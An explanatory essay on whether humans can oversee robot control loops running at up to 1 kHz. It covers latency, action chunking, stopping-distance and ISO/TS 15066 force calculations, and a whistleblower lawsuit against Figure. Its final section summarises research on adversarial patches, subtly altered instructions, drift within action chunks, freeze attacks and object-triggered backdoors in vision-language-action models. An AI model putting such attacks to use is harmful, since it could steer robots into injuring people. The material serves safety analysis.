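# Human oversight of high-frequency robot control loops: what can intervene at a hundred actions per second

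## How robot control loops are layered and how fast each layer runs

Human oversight of a robot means that a person can notice when it is doing something dangerous and keep it from hurting anyone. This was fairly easy in factories for decades because engineers programmed each motion, tested it and put the arm behind a fence. Companies and research groups are now replacing much of that programming with neural networks that turn camera images and verbal instructions into motion, and they want the robots to work next to people in kitchens and warehouses. Some of these networks issue joint commands 200 times a second. A person takes between a quarter of a second and more than a second to notice a fault and press a stop button, and in that time the network sends 50 to 200 commands or more.

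That often matters less than it might seem at 200 commands a second, because many of those commands carry out a decision that a slower computation made earlier.

### The loop and its period

In a control loop, a controller repeatedly reads sensors, computes a command and sends it to the motors. The action rate is the number of commands per second, in hertz (Hz), and the control period is the time between consecutive commands. The period is 10 milliseconds at 100 Hz and 1 millisecond at 1,000 Hz (1 kHz).

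A robot usually runs several such loops at once because its tasks take very different amounts of time to compute. Keeping a joint on target requires frequent corrections, each needing little arithmetic. Working out from an image that the object on the counter is a bowl, and that it belongs in the cupboard, takes far more computation. Roboticists call the function that turns observations into actions a policy. A policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction is a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

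*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives timings for π0, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence with three billion parameters. The model targets 50 Hz, which leaves 20 milliseconds per command. On a high-end consumer graphics card, it needs 46 milliseconds just to process the images and the instruction, before it computes any action. Faster hardware helps, but designers have mostly responded by splitting the work between slow and fast layers.

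### Down the stack of a humanoid

*Helix*, which the American humanoid maker Figure announced in 2025, runs a slow layer above a fast one. The upper layer, System 2, is a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model that runs at 7 to 9 Hz. It takes in camera images, the robot's wrist and finger positions and a command in ordinary language, and outputs a vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the robot should do. The layer below, System 1, is an 80-million-parameter network. It combines that vector with the latest images and joint readings to produce targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head at 200 Hz.

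System 2 writes its vector into shared memory whenever it finishes a pass, and System 1 uses the latest vector without waiting for a new one. At these rates, System 1 issues about 22 to 29 consecutive commands based on a single interpretation of the scene. Figure trained System 1 to handle this delay by adding a time offset between the two layers' inputs, matched to the lag on the real robot.

The original Helix controlled only the upper body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from early 2026, describes a version that also controls the legs and adds a third layer, System 0, below the other two. System 1 still runs at 200 Hz but now sets joint targets for the whole body, using head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors and joint readings. System 0 turns those targets into actuator commands at 1 kHz and handles balance and contact.

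System 0 is the last thing between a bad target and a moving limb. Its inputs are the state of the joints and the motion of the robot's base, with no camera, so it can correct a stumble, but its inputs don't show whether a person's head is in the limb's path. It is a neural network with ten million parameters, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure writes that this layer executes every motion "smoothly, safely, and stably", but the announcement gives no failure rate, and a learned balance controller is not equivalent to a component whose dangerous failures someone has counted.

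In August 2025, Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute described a policy for the Atlas humanoid that controls its whole body at 30 Hz with a single 450-million-parameter network. The network outputs poses for the hands, feet and torso through the same interface that human operators use to steer Atlas remotely. A model predictive controller behind that interface repeatedly plans the next stretch of motion from a physical model of the robot and keeps the robot balanced. Atlas therefore has a learned layer on top of an engineered one, whereas all of Helix 02's layers are learned. A 200 Hz command rate is a design choice, since a capable humanoid's main policy can run more slowly.

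### Command rate, image rate and delay

A robot's action rate is how often it sends commands, though people often quote it as if it described how quickly the robot responds. Response time also depends on how often the policy takes in a new image and how long that image takes to affect motion. A robot can therefore send commands frequently while still acting on old images.

Robots usually receive camera images more slowly than they send commands. In *Robot Control Stack* (2025), a software framework for robot learning, the cameras deliver 30 frames a second, and a faster loop reuses the most recent frame. Joint readings arrive at high frequency, so the loop doesn't need to reuse them. With this arrangement, a robot gets a new image every three or four commands at 100 commands a second, and every six or seven at 200. Figure's two announcements don't give a camera frame rate, so we know that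 System 1 sends commands at 200 Hz but not how often it gets a new image.

The delay between seeing and moving is separate from the rate at which each layer runs. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured each part of this delay on a two-armed robot. They had the arms make small, regular swings in front of a camera, next to a screen that displayed the time, and compared the recorded images with the logged commands and joint readings. An image was 17.7 milliseconds old when the camera timestamped it and took another 32.8 milliseconds to reach the computer. The model, a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5, took 61.6 milliseconds to compute its actions. The corresponding motion came 15.3 milliseconds after a command was sent.

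Those four figures add up to about 127 milliseconds, not counting time in transmission or in queues. A robot running at 100 Hz sends a dozen commands in that time. The same team cut the model's share to 22 milliseconds by having it refine its actions in two steps instead of ten, which lowers the total to about 88. The remaining 66 milliseconds come from the camera and the arm, so a faster model can't remove them. Cheaper equipment can add more delay. *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025) reports that an ordinary USB camera at 30 frames a second lagged by about two frames, or 67 milliseconds, on its own.

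In a common mode of operation, the computer sends each joint of the arm a target position at every tick, and the joint follows with a lag. According to *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026), the lag is constant while the arm moves steadily, but at a start or a stop the joint approaches its target along an exponential curve. The arm therefore keeps moving for a time after the computer commands it to stand still.

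### Action chunks

Action chunking, which nearly all current VLAs use, causes the largest gap between command rate and image rate. The policy computes a sequence of future actions, called a chunk, from a single observation, and the robot executes them in order. This lets the robot receive commands more often than the model runs. It also makes the motion more consistent, since the actions within a chunk belong to one plan.

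The drawback of action chunking is that the policy runs open-loop, without camera feedback, until the next observation, as *SmolVLA* (2025) notes. In Black and colleagues' experiments, π0.5 produced 50 actions at a time, a full second of motion at 50 Hz, and by default the robot executed 25 of them, or half a second, before it paused for a new chunk. Atlas's policy predicts 48 actions, or 1.6 seconds of motion, and Boston Dynamics generally has the robot execute 24, or 0.8 seconds, before the policy runs again.

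Suppose a robot runs at 100 Hz and executes half a second of motion per chunk. It sends 50 commands from one image. The last of them leaves 0.49 seconds after the first, and if the cameras, computer and motors are about as fast as those that Wu and colleagues measured, the first was already 0.127 seconds behind the world when it took effect. The final movement in the chunk therefore rests on a picture more than 0.6 seconds old. The lower layers are still correcting the joints throughout, so the robot keeps its balance and tracks its path accurately. It just tracks a path that someone may since have stepped into. (An attacker can use the same interval, since one corrupted image may steer a whole chunk.)

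*FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long such a robot takes to respond to an unexpected event if it keeps moving while the next chunk is being computed. Let L be the computing time and E the time between the starts of two computations. The robot responds after L if the event happens just before the policy takes in an observation, and after L + E if it happens just after, because the policy can't register the event until the next observation. Events fall at random moments, so the average is L + E/2. If the robot stands still during each computation, the worst case grows to 2L + E and the average to 1.5L + E/2.

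At 30 Hz, with the shortest workable interval between computations, average response times range from 78 to 799 milliseconds. The shortest required a new sampling method and a fast graphics card, while the longest came from a robot that pauses to compute on a cheap card. By the same formula, the default setup of Black and colleagues, with about 90 milliseconds for the model and network together and 500 milliseconds of execution, takes roughly 390 milliseconds on average and 680 at worst. Camera and motor delays add to these figures. A policy that issues 50 commands a second can therefore take about as long as an attentive human to respond when someone reaches into its path.

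Executing fewer actions per chunk helps up to a point. Black and colleagues give the example of an arm with an obstacle in front of it. If the old chunk goes over the obstacle and the new one goes under it, switching partway through makes the arm jump violently. Their method keeps the old actions that will run before the new chunk is ready and fits the rest of the new chunk to them.

Some systems reuse the slow part of the computation. *TIDAL* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the period of open-loop execution plus computing time an "execution blind spot". Its method stores the large model's interpretation of the scene and reruns only the part that generates actions, using fresh joint readings and a simple motion signal from the camera. This shortened the update cycle from about 400 milliseconds to about 110. Performance rose 2.5-fold on average on tasks where the robot had to catch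 a moving object, but fell slightly on tasks where nothing moved.

*Acting While Understanding* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits a model called UniVLA in a similar way. The full model ran 3.4 passes a second and the separated action module ran 35.6, while average success on six real-robot tasks rose from 78 to 93 percent (with only ten trials per task). Between full-model passes, the action module works from current joint readings, recent actions and a stored interpretation of an older image. Its fast feedback covers only the robot's own body, so a bystander's safety depends on the slower image updates.

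### How much time an intervention has

Human oversight of a robot may still be possible even if nobody can check 100 commands a second, because an intervention has to finish before harm occurs rather than match the action rate. The time available for that depends on the robot's speed, distance and brakes.

Let a robot arm move at speed v when something goes wrong. A delay τ passes before braking starts, which covers detecting the fault, deciding to stop and transmitting the order. During that time the arm covers the distance vτ. It then brakes with deceleration a, which takes a time v/a. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). The distance before standstill is

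D = vτ + v²/(2a),

and the total stopping time is T = τ + v/a.

An arm moving at v = 1 m/s with a braking deceleration of a = 10 m/s² stops in 0.1 seconds, over 5 centimetres. If the brakes act after a delay of 10 milliseconds, one control period at 100 Hz, the arm travels 1 centimetre before braking and 6 centimetres in total. With a delay of half a second, the total is 55 centimetres. The table gives other combinations of speed and delay for the same brakes.

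| Delay before braking | at 0.5 m/s | at 1 m/s | at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 2 cm | 6 cm | 22 cm |
| 100 ms | 6 cm | 15 cm | 40 cm |
| 500 ms | 26 cm | 55 cm | 120 cm |
| 1 s | 51 cm | 105 cm | 220 cm |

The action rate affects stopping distance only through τ, because a check that runs once per cycle may have to wait up to one period. Raising the rate of such a check from 100 Hz to 1 kHz saves at most 9 milliseconds, or 0.9 centimetres at 1 m/s, and the braking distance stays at 5 centimetres. For a human with a button, though, the delay accounts for 50 of the 55 centimetres, so better brakes would hardly help.

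The formula can be rearranged to give a deadline for braking. If a person is a distance d away, braking must begin within τ = (d − v²/(2a))/v. At 1 m/s and 20 centimetres, this is 150 milliseconds, so a safety mechanism on a 100 Hz robot could let 15 commands pass and still brake in time. At 5 centimetres the deadline is zero, so even the fastest monitor could not stop the arm before contact, and only a lower initial speed would have helped.

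Operators can also change a robot's speed after training. Boston Dynamics found it could run its policies at 1.5 to 2 times the speed of the original demonstrations without much effect on performance. Doubling the speed doubles the distance the robot covers during the delay and quadruples its braking distance.

All of this assumes the arm keeps a constant speed until the brakes act. A faulty command may well accelerate the arm, which would make D larger.

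### Approving, supervising and setting limits

"Human oversight" can mean three arrangements, and the stopping distance comes out very differently under each.

At 100 Hz, a person approving each action before the robot carries it out would have to make 360,000 decisions an hour, with 10 milliseconds for each. If the person approved whole chunks of actions instead, a robot that executes half a second per chunk would need two approvals a second or would stand idle most of the time. The image each chunk was based on would also become more outdated during the review. A person can approve an instruction in advance, such as Helix 02's "Walk to the dishwasher and open it", but this approves only the goal and leaves every movement toward it open.

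Under supervision, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Developers commonly test these systems this way. In *Habilis-β* (2026), Tommoro Robotics ran its policy for an hour on a humanoid doing logistics work and counted each time a person had to step in, either because an operator aborted the run, for instance with the emergency stop, or because the robot exceeded its time limit. The average time between interventions was 137 seconds, against 46 for π0.5 on the same work. At 100 Hz, a robot sends nearly 14,000 commands in 137 seconds. The count includes interventions for slowness as well as danger, so it measures how often the robot needed help but is a poor measure of how often anyone was at risk. Figure used a stricter rule when it tested Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02, in 30 unfamiliar homes. It counted an attempt as a failure if a human made even one safety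 intervention, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (September 2026). In both cases τ is the human's delay, and the right-hand side of the table above shows the effect of that delay with a fast arm.

The remaining option is for a person to set limits in advance, such as how fast the robot may move, how hard it may push or under what conditions it must halt, and for a mechanism to enforce them at machine speed. Black and colleagues triggered such a limit by accident when they added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay to a method that averages overlapping chunks. The arms oscillated so strongly that the robot's protective stop activated. Someone had chosen the threshold long before, so nobody had to judge the oscillation as it happened, and the human share of τ was zero. But a threshold detects only the kind of motion it measures. One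 meant for violent shaking would not have stopped an arm moving smoothly and at a permitted speed towards somebody's face.

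## How quickly a wrong command becomes an injury

A wrong command causes injury only after a limb has picked up speed, reached a person and pressed hard enough to do damage. That often takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, which is enough time for several corrections at 100 commands a second. If the robot is already moving fast next to a person, or already touching one, there may be no time for a correction.

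### A fault that starts from rest

If a faulty command makes a stationary robot arm accelerate at 10 m/s², roughly the acceleration of a falling object, then after t seconds the arm is moving at 10t m/s and has travelled 5t² metres. If brakes then slow it at the same rate, it travels another 5t² metres before it stops.

| Time since the fault | Speed | Distance so far | Total distance if braking starts now |
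|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.1 m/s | 0.5 mm | 1 mm |
| 25 ms | 0.25 m/s | 3 mm | 6 mm |
| 100 ms | 1 m/s | 5 cm | 10 cm |
| 250 ms | 2.5 m/s | 31 cm | 63 cm |

The distance grows with the square of the time, so a single bad command among good ones barely moves the arm. At 100 Hz it moves the arm half a millimetre and leaves it moving at 0.1 m/s, which the next command can cancel. The dangerous errors last for many periods, as a bad action chunk can. Half a second of acceleration in the wrong direction would carry the arm 1.25 metres and bring it to 5 m/s, unless it reached its top speed or the end of its range first.

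Stronger motors shorten all of these times. An arm that accelerates at 50 m/s² moves 2.5 millimetres in the first 10 milliseconds and 25 centimetres in the first 100.

Starting from rest also protects someone half a metre away far better than someone whose face is a centimetre from the gripper. Accelerating at 10 m/s², the arm crosses that centimetre in 45 milliseconds and reaches the face at 0.45 m/s, about three times the speed the contact limits below allow there.

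### An arm that is already moving

In the middle of a task, the arm may already be moving fast when a fault begins. If it is moving at 2 m/s towards a person 10 centimetres away, it will reach them in 50 milliseconds without braking. It needs 20 centimetres to stop, so it will hit the person even if it brakes immediately, but braking can reduce the speed of impact. If the brakes act at once, the arm hits at 1.4 m/s. With a delay of 20 milliseconds it hits at 1.7 m/s, and with a delay of 50 milliseconds it hits at full speed.

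People also move towards robots. Under ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, designers assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s for anyone whose speed no sensor measures, and 2 m/s once the person is within half a metre, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025). If someone reaches at 2 m/s towards an arm approaching at 1 m/s, a 30-centimetre gap closes in a tenth of a second. The brakes can remove only the robot's third of that closing speed. If a person runs into a robot that is standing still, no controller can prevent the collision.

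### From first touch to peak force

Once the robot touches someone, the tissue compresses and the force on it rises. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, which sets limits on that force and gives a method for converting them into speed limits. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct the derivation of the speed limits step by step. They report that ISO has since included the method unchanged in an annex of ISO 10218-2:2025, its standard for installing industrial robots.

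In the model, the body part is a spring of stiffness k between two masses, m_h and m_r, which are the portions of the person and the robot that take part in the collision. The robot arrives at speed v and the person is at rest. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up, until both move at the same speed. Compression and force are greatest at that moment.

Conservation of momentum fixes how much of the robot's energy has gone into the spring by then. It is ½μv², where

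μ = 1/(1/m_h + 1/m_r)

is the reduced mass of the pair, which is always smaller than the lighter of the two. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k). If F is the largest force the body part may experience, the two energies are equal at the highest permitted speed, ½μv² = F²/(2k), and therefore

v = F/√(μk).

The same model gives the timing. During compression the force follows the first quarter of a sine wave whose full period is 2π√(μ/k), so it peaks after

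t = (π/2)√(μ/k).

Speed doesn't appear in this expression, so a faster blow raises the peak without changing when it occurs. Zanella and colleagues plot a simulation in which a 3 kg mass hits a 1 kg mass through a very soft spring of 5 newtons per metre. The formula puts the peak at 0.61 seconds, and their curve peaks at 0.6. Human tissue is thousands of times stiffer than that spring, so real impacts are far shorter.

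The specification assigns each body region a permitted force, a stiffness and an effective mass. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reprints the table. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, and a chest has an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. The permitted force for either is 140 newtons under sustained pressure and 280 newtons in a transient contact, which lasts less than half a second. The limit for the face is 65 newtons in both cases, because the doubling for short contacts doesn't apply to the head. The table below applies these values to a robot arm with an effective mass of 5 kg. In the last two rows, the body part is trapped against something solid and can't recoil, so m_h is infinite and μ is the robot's full 5 kg.

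| Contact | Permitted force | Reduced mass | Permitted speed | Time to peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to recoil | 280 N | 0.54 kg | 1.4 m/s | 4 ms |
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 N | 4.4 kg | 0.84 m/s | 21 ms |
| Face, free to recoil | 65 N | 2.3 kg | 0.16 m/s | 9 ms |
| Hand, trapped | 140 N | 5 kg | 0.23 m/s | 13 ms |
| Chest, trapped | 140 N | 5 kg | 0.40 m/s | 22 ms |

These speeds are rough estimates. For the Franka Panda, a common research arm to which the specification's method assigns 5.5 kg, Zanella and colleagues calculate 0.88 m/s for the chest and 2.0 m/s for the hand, and only the chest speed is close to the one above. Their hand speed implies a permitted force of about 400 newtons. Designers can use the force limits directly or multiply separate pressure limits by a contact area, and that choice may well explain the difference.

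A controller can do little to soften a blow once contact begins. The force on a free hand peaks after 4 milliseconds, less than half a control period at 100 Hz, so on average the peak comes before the computer sends its next command. On the arm that Wu and colleagues timed, motion then lagged the command by another 15 milliseconds. Even if brakes came on at the instant of contact and slowed the robot at 10 m/s², the peak force would fall by only about 2 percent on the hand and about 15 percent on the chest. Halving the robot's speed before contact halves the peak force in both cases.

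In a free impact, the severity of the injury depends almost entirely on the robot's speed at first contact, so a person or a system has to limit that speed beforehand.

### What a speed limit costs

The permitted speed depends heavily on which part of the body the robot might hit. Zanella and colleagues note that most industrial installations lack the sensors to determine this, so they have to plan for the worst case, a blow to the face. For the Franka arm, that means a limit of 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if the person might also be trapped. With good information about the body part and the arm's posture, the same arm could average 1.5 m/s near a chest and 2.2 m/s near a hand. Companies have a reason to prefer these higher speeds because they make the robot more useful, but the safety of those speeds depends on how accurate the robot's perception is.

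According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the final draft of the 2025 standard includes a simpler rule, a reduced-speed mode in which any contact below 0.25 m/s counts as safe. The contact model gives lower limits even for a light arm, at 0.16 m/s for a face and 0.23 m/s for a trapped hand.

A heavier robot changes some of these figures more than others. Suppose a 70 kg humanoid walks into someone and half of its mass takes part in the collision. The permitted speed for a free hand only falls from 1.4 to 1.3 m/s, because the hand is so light that it gets knocked aside whatever hits it. For the chest, the speed falls from 0.84 to 0.41 m/s, and for a trapped hand it falls to 0.09 m/s.

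### A hand that can't get away

A robot may also already be in contact with a person when the fault occurs. It might be handing someone a cup, steadying a person's arm or closing its fingers around an object that someone is still holding. The distance to the person is then zero, so the time before an injury depends on how fast the force can rise.

Suppose a 5 kg arm rests against a hand lying flat on a table, and a faulty command makes the motors push with 150 newtons. In the spring model, ignoring damping, the force on the hand is 150 × (1 − cos(t√(k/m_r))). It passes the sustained limit of 140 newtons after 12 milliseconds and peaks at 300 newtons, twice the motor force, after 26 milliseconds. The arm then bounces a little, and the force settles at 150 newtons until the command ends. With a 0.2 kg gripper finger in place of the arm, the force would pass 140 newtons in 2.5 milliseconds if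 the motor could deliver its full force instantly. A real motor takes time to build up force, so in a grip that build-up determines how quickly the force on the hand rises, and inertia offers almost no protection.

Limits set in advance also work here. In this model, a push from rest produces at most twice the motor force, so capping the motors at 70 newtons limits the force at the hand to 140 newtons.

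When a robot traps a hand, even a late reaction can reduce the injury, because the harm continues after the first peak in force, unlike in a free impact. The specification allows up to twice the sustained force limit on a trapped hand if the contact lasts less than half a second. Machines can easily release the hand within that time, but a person with a stop button will often be too slow. Stopping the arm isn't enough, because an arm that halts and holds its position keeps squeezing.

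Collision tests support the value of a quick reaction. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports tests on two common arms, a UR10e and a KUKA iiwa. The formula in ISO/TS 15066 allowed 0.13 m/s in a clamping scenario. With a pressure-sensitive skin wired to the emergency stop, the measured forces stayed within limits at up to 0.45 m/s. The skin also cushions the impact, so the faster stop accounts for only part of that gain.

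The specification seems weakest on trapped body parts. Zanella and colleagues point out that it lowers the permitted force for sustained contact but keeps the same collision formula, which treats the hand as a 0.6 kg mass that can recoil. For the 5 kg arm, this formula allows 0.70 m/s. If the hand is stuck, an arm at that speed produces a peak force of about 430 newtons, three times the limit. They find the largest errors of this kind for the neck, arms and hands, which are soft or light. Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, a critique named after the specification, show that it defines transient contact in one place by whether the body part can recoil and in another by how short the contact is. A brief blow to a trapped hand is transient under only the second definition, so two careful assessors can end up with force limits that differ by a factor of two.

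### Where the force limits come from

Most of the force limits are based on a University of Mainz study in which researchers slowly pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. Those limits therefore mark the onset of pain. Pain begins well before tissue damage, so a robot that slightly exceeds one of the limits is unlikely to injure a healthy adult.

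It is harder to establish how much worse an impact must be before it injures someone. According to Zanella and colleagues, the figures come mainly from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. These data cover fractures reasonably well but bruises and minor wounds poorly. The Mainz volunteers felt slow pressure, so the doubling for short impacts is based on separate experiments. The volunteers were also healthy adults, whereas the companies building humanoids want to put the robots in homes with small children and frail old people. The specification describes its limits as provisional and based on a restricted set of data.

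A force limit also assumes a blunt contact. The permitted speed is proportional to the area over which the robot touches the person, and the tabulated forces assume an area of at most one square centimetre. A screwdriver or kitchen knife concentrates the same force on a tiny fraction of that area, so a speed that is harmless with an empty gripper can cause a serious wound. This is one reason ISO's 2025 revision now calls only applications collaborative, not robots. An application includes the tool, the object in the gripper and whatever stands nearby. That approach is hard to apply to a household robot that picks up dozens of different objects a day, because each object changes the contact.

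The specification estimates the robot's mass as half the moving mass plus the payload, but the mass a person feels in a collision depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. The estimate usually makes the limit lower than necessary, but in some postures it makes the limit too high.

For these reasons, engineers measure forces on the finished installation rather than relying on the formula alone. Bricher and Müller did this with a KUKA iiwa, driving it into a measuring device ten times at each of five speeds. They tested motion towards the operator and downward motion that could squeeze a hand. Force depended strongly on speed when the arm moved towards the operator, while in the downward motion pressure mattered too. The controller was set to stop the robot at an external torque of 20 newton-metres in any joint, so the readings reflect both the impact and the stop. They apply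 to one robot with one tool on one task, and don't cover a learned policy that can move the arm in ways nobody tested.

### The Gruendel lawsuit

Few comparable measurements on humanoids are public, and the best-known ones are in dispute. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in California federal court on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says Figure fired him days after he warned its executives about the robots.

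*‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post about the complaint, lists his main allegations. He claims that in impact tests the Figure 02 humanoid produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. He also claims that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee when it punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash 6 millimetres deep, and that Figure dropped a certification of its emergency stop.

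The multiple of 20 is hard to interpret without knowing which body region's limit it refers to. Twenty times the limit for a face is 1,300 newtons, and twenty times the sustained limit for a hand is 2,800. In the spring model, force is proportional to speed, so either figure would correspond to an arm moving at 20 times the permitted speed, or to a somewhat slower arm with more mass. An emergency stop could not have lowered the first peak of such a blow, but it could have freed someone the robot had pinned or prevented a second blow. For that it has to work every time, and certification is meant to establish that it does.

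Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and will refute his allegations in court, according to *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025). By then the company had already introduced the Figure 02's successor. *Leader spotlight* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026), a December 2026 profile of Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, still covered the suit.

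## How fast adversarial inputs take effect and how long they last

Faulty commands can come from a bug or a badly trained network, but an attacker can also cause them with an adversarial input, which is an image, instruction or sensor reading chosen to make a policy misbehave. The input can change when the fault begins, how long it lasts and which way the arm moves, and the attacker may be able to time it for when the arm is moving fast and somebody is next to it. The distances and force limits above still apply, because the input doesn't change how quickly the arm accelerates or brakes.

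### Why an image or a sentence can steer a robot

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes three parts that modern VLAs share. A visual encoder turns camera images into lists of numbers, a language model combines these with the instruction and sometimes with joint readings, and an action decoder converts the result into robot commands. None of these parts has to output an explicit position for an object, such as a bowl, that a separate program could check before the arm moves. A change in the image or the wording can therefore alter the motion without passing such a check. Developers usually build the first two parts from models trained on web images and text, so VLAs inherit known weaknesses of chatbots and image classifiers.

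Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, offer a more specific explanation of why printed patterns, or patches, can misdirect a robot when placed in its view. To compute an action, the network gives each part of the image a weight, and the weights add up to one. The robot needs much of that weight on its gripper and the object it is reaching for. If a patch attracts most of it, little remains for the things the robot has to locate, and the arm moves off course.

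Most studies give the attacker a full copy of the model, known as white-box access. This is easier to get for OpenVLA, a widely studied model, because it is open source. The attacker in *DRIFT* (2026) needs the copy only to prepare the patch, then uses the same patch for every task and scene without any connection to the robot.

### One bad image

The briefest attack corrupts a single observation. Its effect lasts at least until the robot acts on a new observation, which can take half a second or more if the policy outputs actions in chunks. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) describes the same effect on a real robot without an attacker. An isolated spike of sensor noise could produce a bad chunk that affected several later timesteps.

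Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, measured how much a patch changed the direction a robot's policy commanded in the first frame after the patch appeared. In simulation, most of the commands were 30 to 60 degrees off from what the policy would have commanded without the patch.

OpenVLA, the main model in their tests, computes one action at a time, so a clean image could correct the error fairly soon. A chunked policy would keep executing actions it had already computed. If it turned an arm moving at 1 m/s by that much and held the new direction for half a second, the arm would end up 26 to 50 centimetres from where it should be. The arm never speeds up in this example, so a speed limit alone would not catch the error.

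The next clean image doesn't necessarily correct the error an adversarial image caused. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error to a robot's action in many different states and measured whether it grew or shrank when the robot either replayed the rest of its action chunk or computed a new plan. Neither reliably shrank the error, and where replaying made it grow, replanning rarely reversed the growth. Goyal concludes that developers should train policies to recover from deviations, because ordinary imitation of demonstrations doesn't reliably teach this.

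### Patches and instructions that persist

A patch taped to a table in view of a fixed camera appears in every image, so each new observation renews the attack. Replanning more often doesn't help in this case, though it would help a robot recover from one bad image. Yin and Zhang found that once the network's attention shifts to a patch, it tends to stay there over the following steps.

In the 2026 experiments by Wang and colleagues, an older type of patch caused only brief deviations, from which the robot typically recovered. Their own patch caused oscillations, overshoots and detours that kept undoing the robot's corrections. It worked less well on short, tightly constrained movements, because the robot could often correct small deviations before the task ended. Altered images may also lose their effect after a wrong movement, because the movement often shifts the camera's viewpoint, as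 Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *FreezeVLA*.

Some attacks begin during training. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) tests a policy trained to misbehave when a particular box is in the scene. In normal scenes it completed 91 percent of its tasks, compared with 95 percent for an untampered policy, so ordinary testing might well miss the tampering. Such an attack can stay inactive for months and then start as soon as the object comes into view.

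An adversarial instruction persists because the policy rereads it every time it replans. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) changed a few characters of an instruction so that a person would still read it as the original command. A robot that was told to put a bowl on the stove placed it on a plate instead. Each movement in such an attack may be gentle and within every limit, and any harm comes from the result. But the text exists before the robot moves, so a person or a program has time to check it.

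### Drift within a chunk

An attacker can also spread an error across a chunk of actions in steps too small to stand out. *ActFovea* (2026) mentions one such attack, SilentDrift, in which smooth deviations add up between observations of the scene.

Suppose a robot at 100 Hz executes 50 commands per chunk, and each one moves the gripper 1 millimetre too far to the left. This adds only 0.1 m/s to its sideways speed, but after half a second the gripper is 5 centimetres off. If the robot is cutting an apple, that may be enough for the knife to cut the hand steadying it. The lower control layers track the drifting path. The next observation may reveal the error, but if the attacker still controls the images, the next chunk can add another 5 centimetres.

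### Freezing

*FreezeVLA* describes an attack that makes a robot stop by altering images, changing no pixel by more than 4 of 255 brightness levels. The models output the signal for "do nothing" or "finished", largely regardless of the instruction. The success rate ranged from 60 percent for π0 to 95 percent for OpenVLA.

A freeze can last a long time because a stationary robot keeps seeing nearly the same image. It can also look like standby or a finished task, so people may take a while to notice.

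Researchers disagree about how serious it is when an attack only stalls a robot. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks that make robots break safety rules, argues that a stall may not be a safety violation. *FreezeVLA* considers inaction as serious as a wrong action and gives the examples of a halted surgical procedure and a vehicle that stops suddenly in traffic. The danger of a stall depends on what the robot is doing at the time.

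An arm that freezes above a table with an empty gripper is harmless, but one that freezes while pinning someone's hand may keep squeezing, and a walking robot may need new targets to stay upright. Even a deliberate stop is risky in the middle of a task, so *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* counts dropped objects, lost grips and disturbed surroundings after another controller takes over from a compromised policy.

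### Failed tasks and dangerous motion

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024), presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, is one of the earliest patch studies on VLAs. (Its first two authors share surnames with those of the 2026 patch study, but the teams are different.) The researchers attacked four versions of OpenVLA in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Without a patch, the robot failed 23.5 percent of the time on average. A patch of random noise raised this to 28.3 percent, and the most effective adversarial patches raised it to 100 percent.

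The researchers then tried a patch on a real UR10e arm with one fixed webcam. The attack succeeded in more than 43 percent of 100 trials. They write that the arm's erratic movements put people and surroundings at risk, but the success rate counts failed tasks and doesn't measure how fast the arm moved or how close it came to anyone.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took another approach in *RedVLA*, counting unsafe events separately from failed tasks. They placed one hazardous object in a simulated scene without altering the camera images or the instruction. The table compares their results with those of the other studies.

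| Study | Robot or simulator | Attacker's access | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ICCV 2025 | LIBERO; UR10e arm | Full model; places a patch | Failed tasks | Up to 100% in simulation; over 43% on the arm |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | ROKAE arm, 50 trials per condition | Part of the model and the start of a run; places a patch | Completed tasks | Fell from 72% to 12% and from 58% to 8% |
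| Yin and Zhang | PiPER arm, 500 attacked trials | Full model; places a patch | Completed tasks | 23% under attack |
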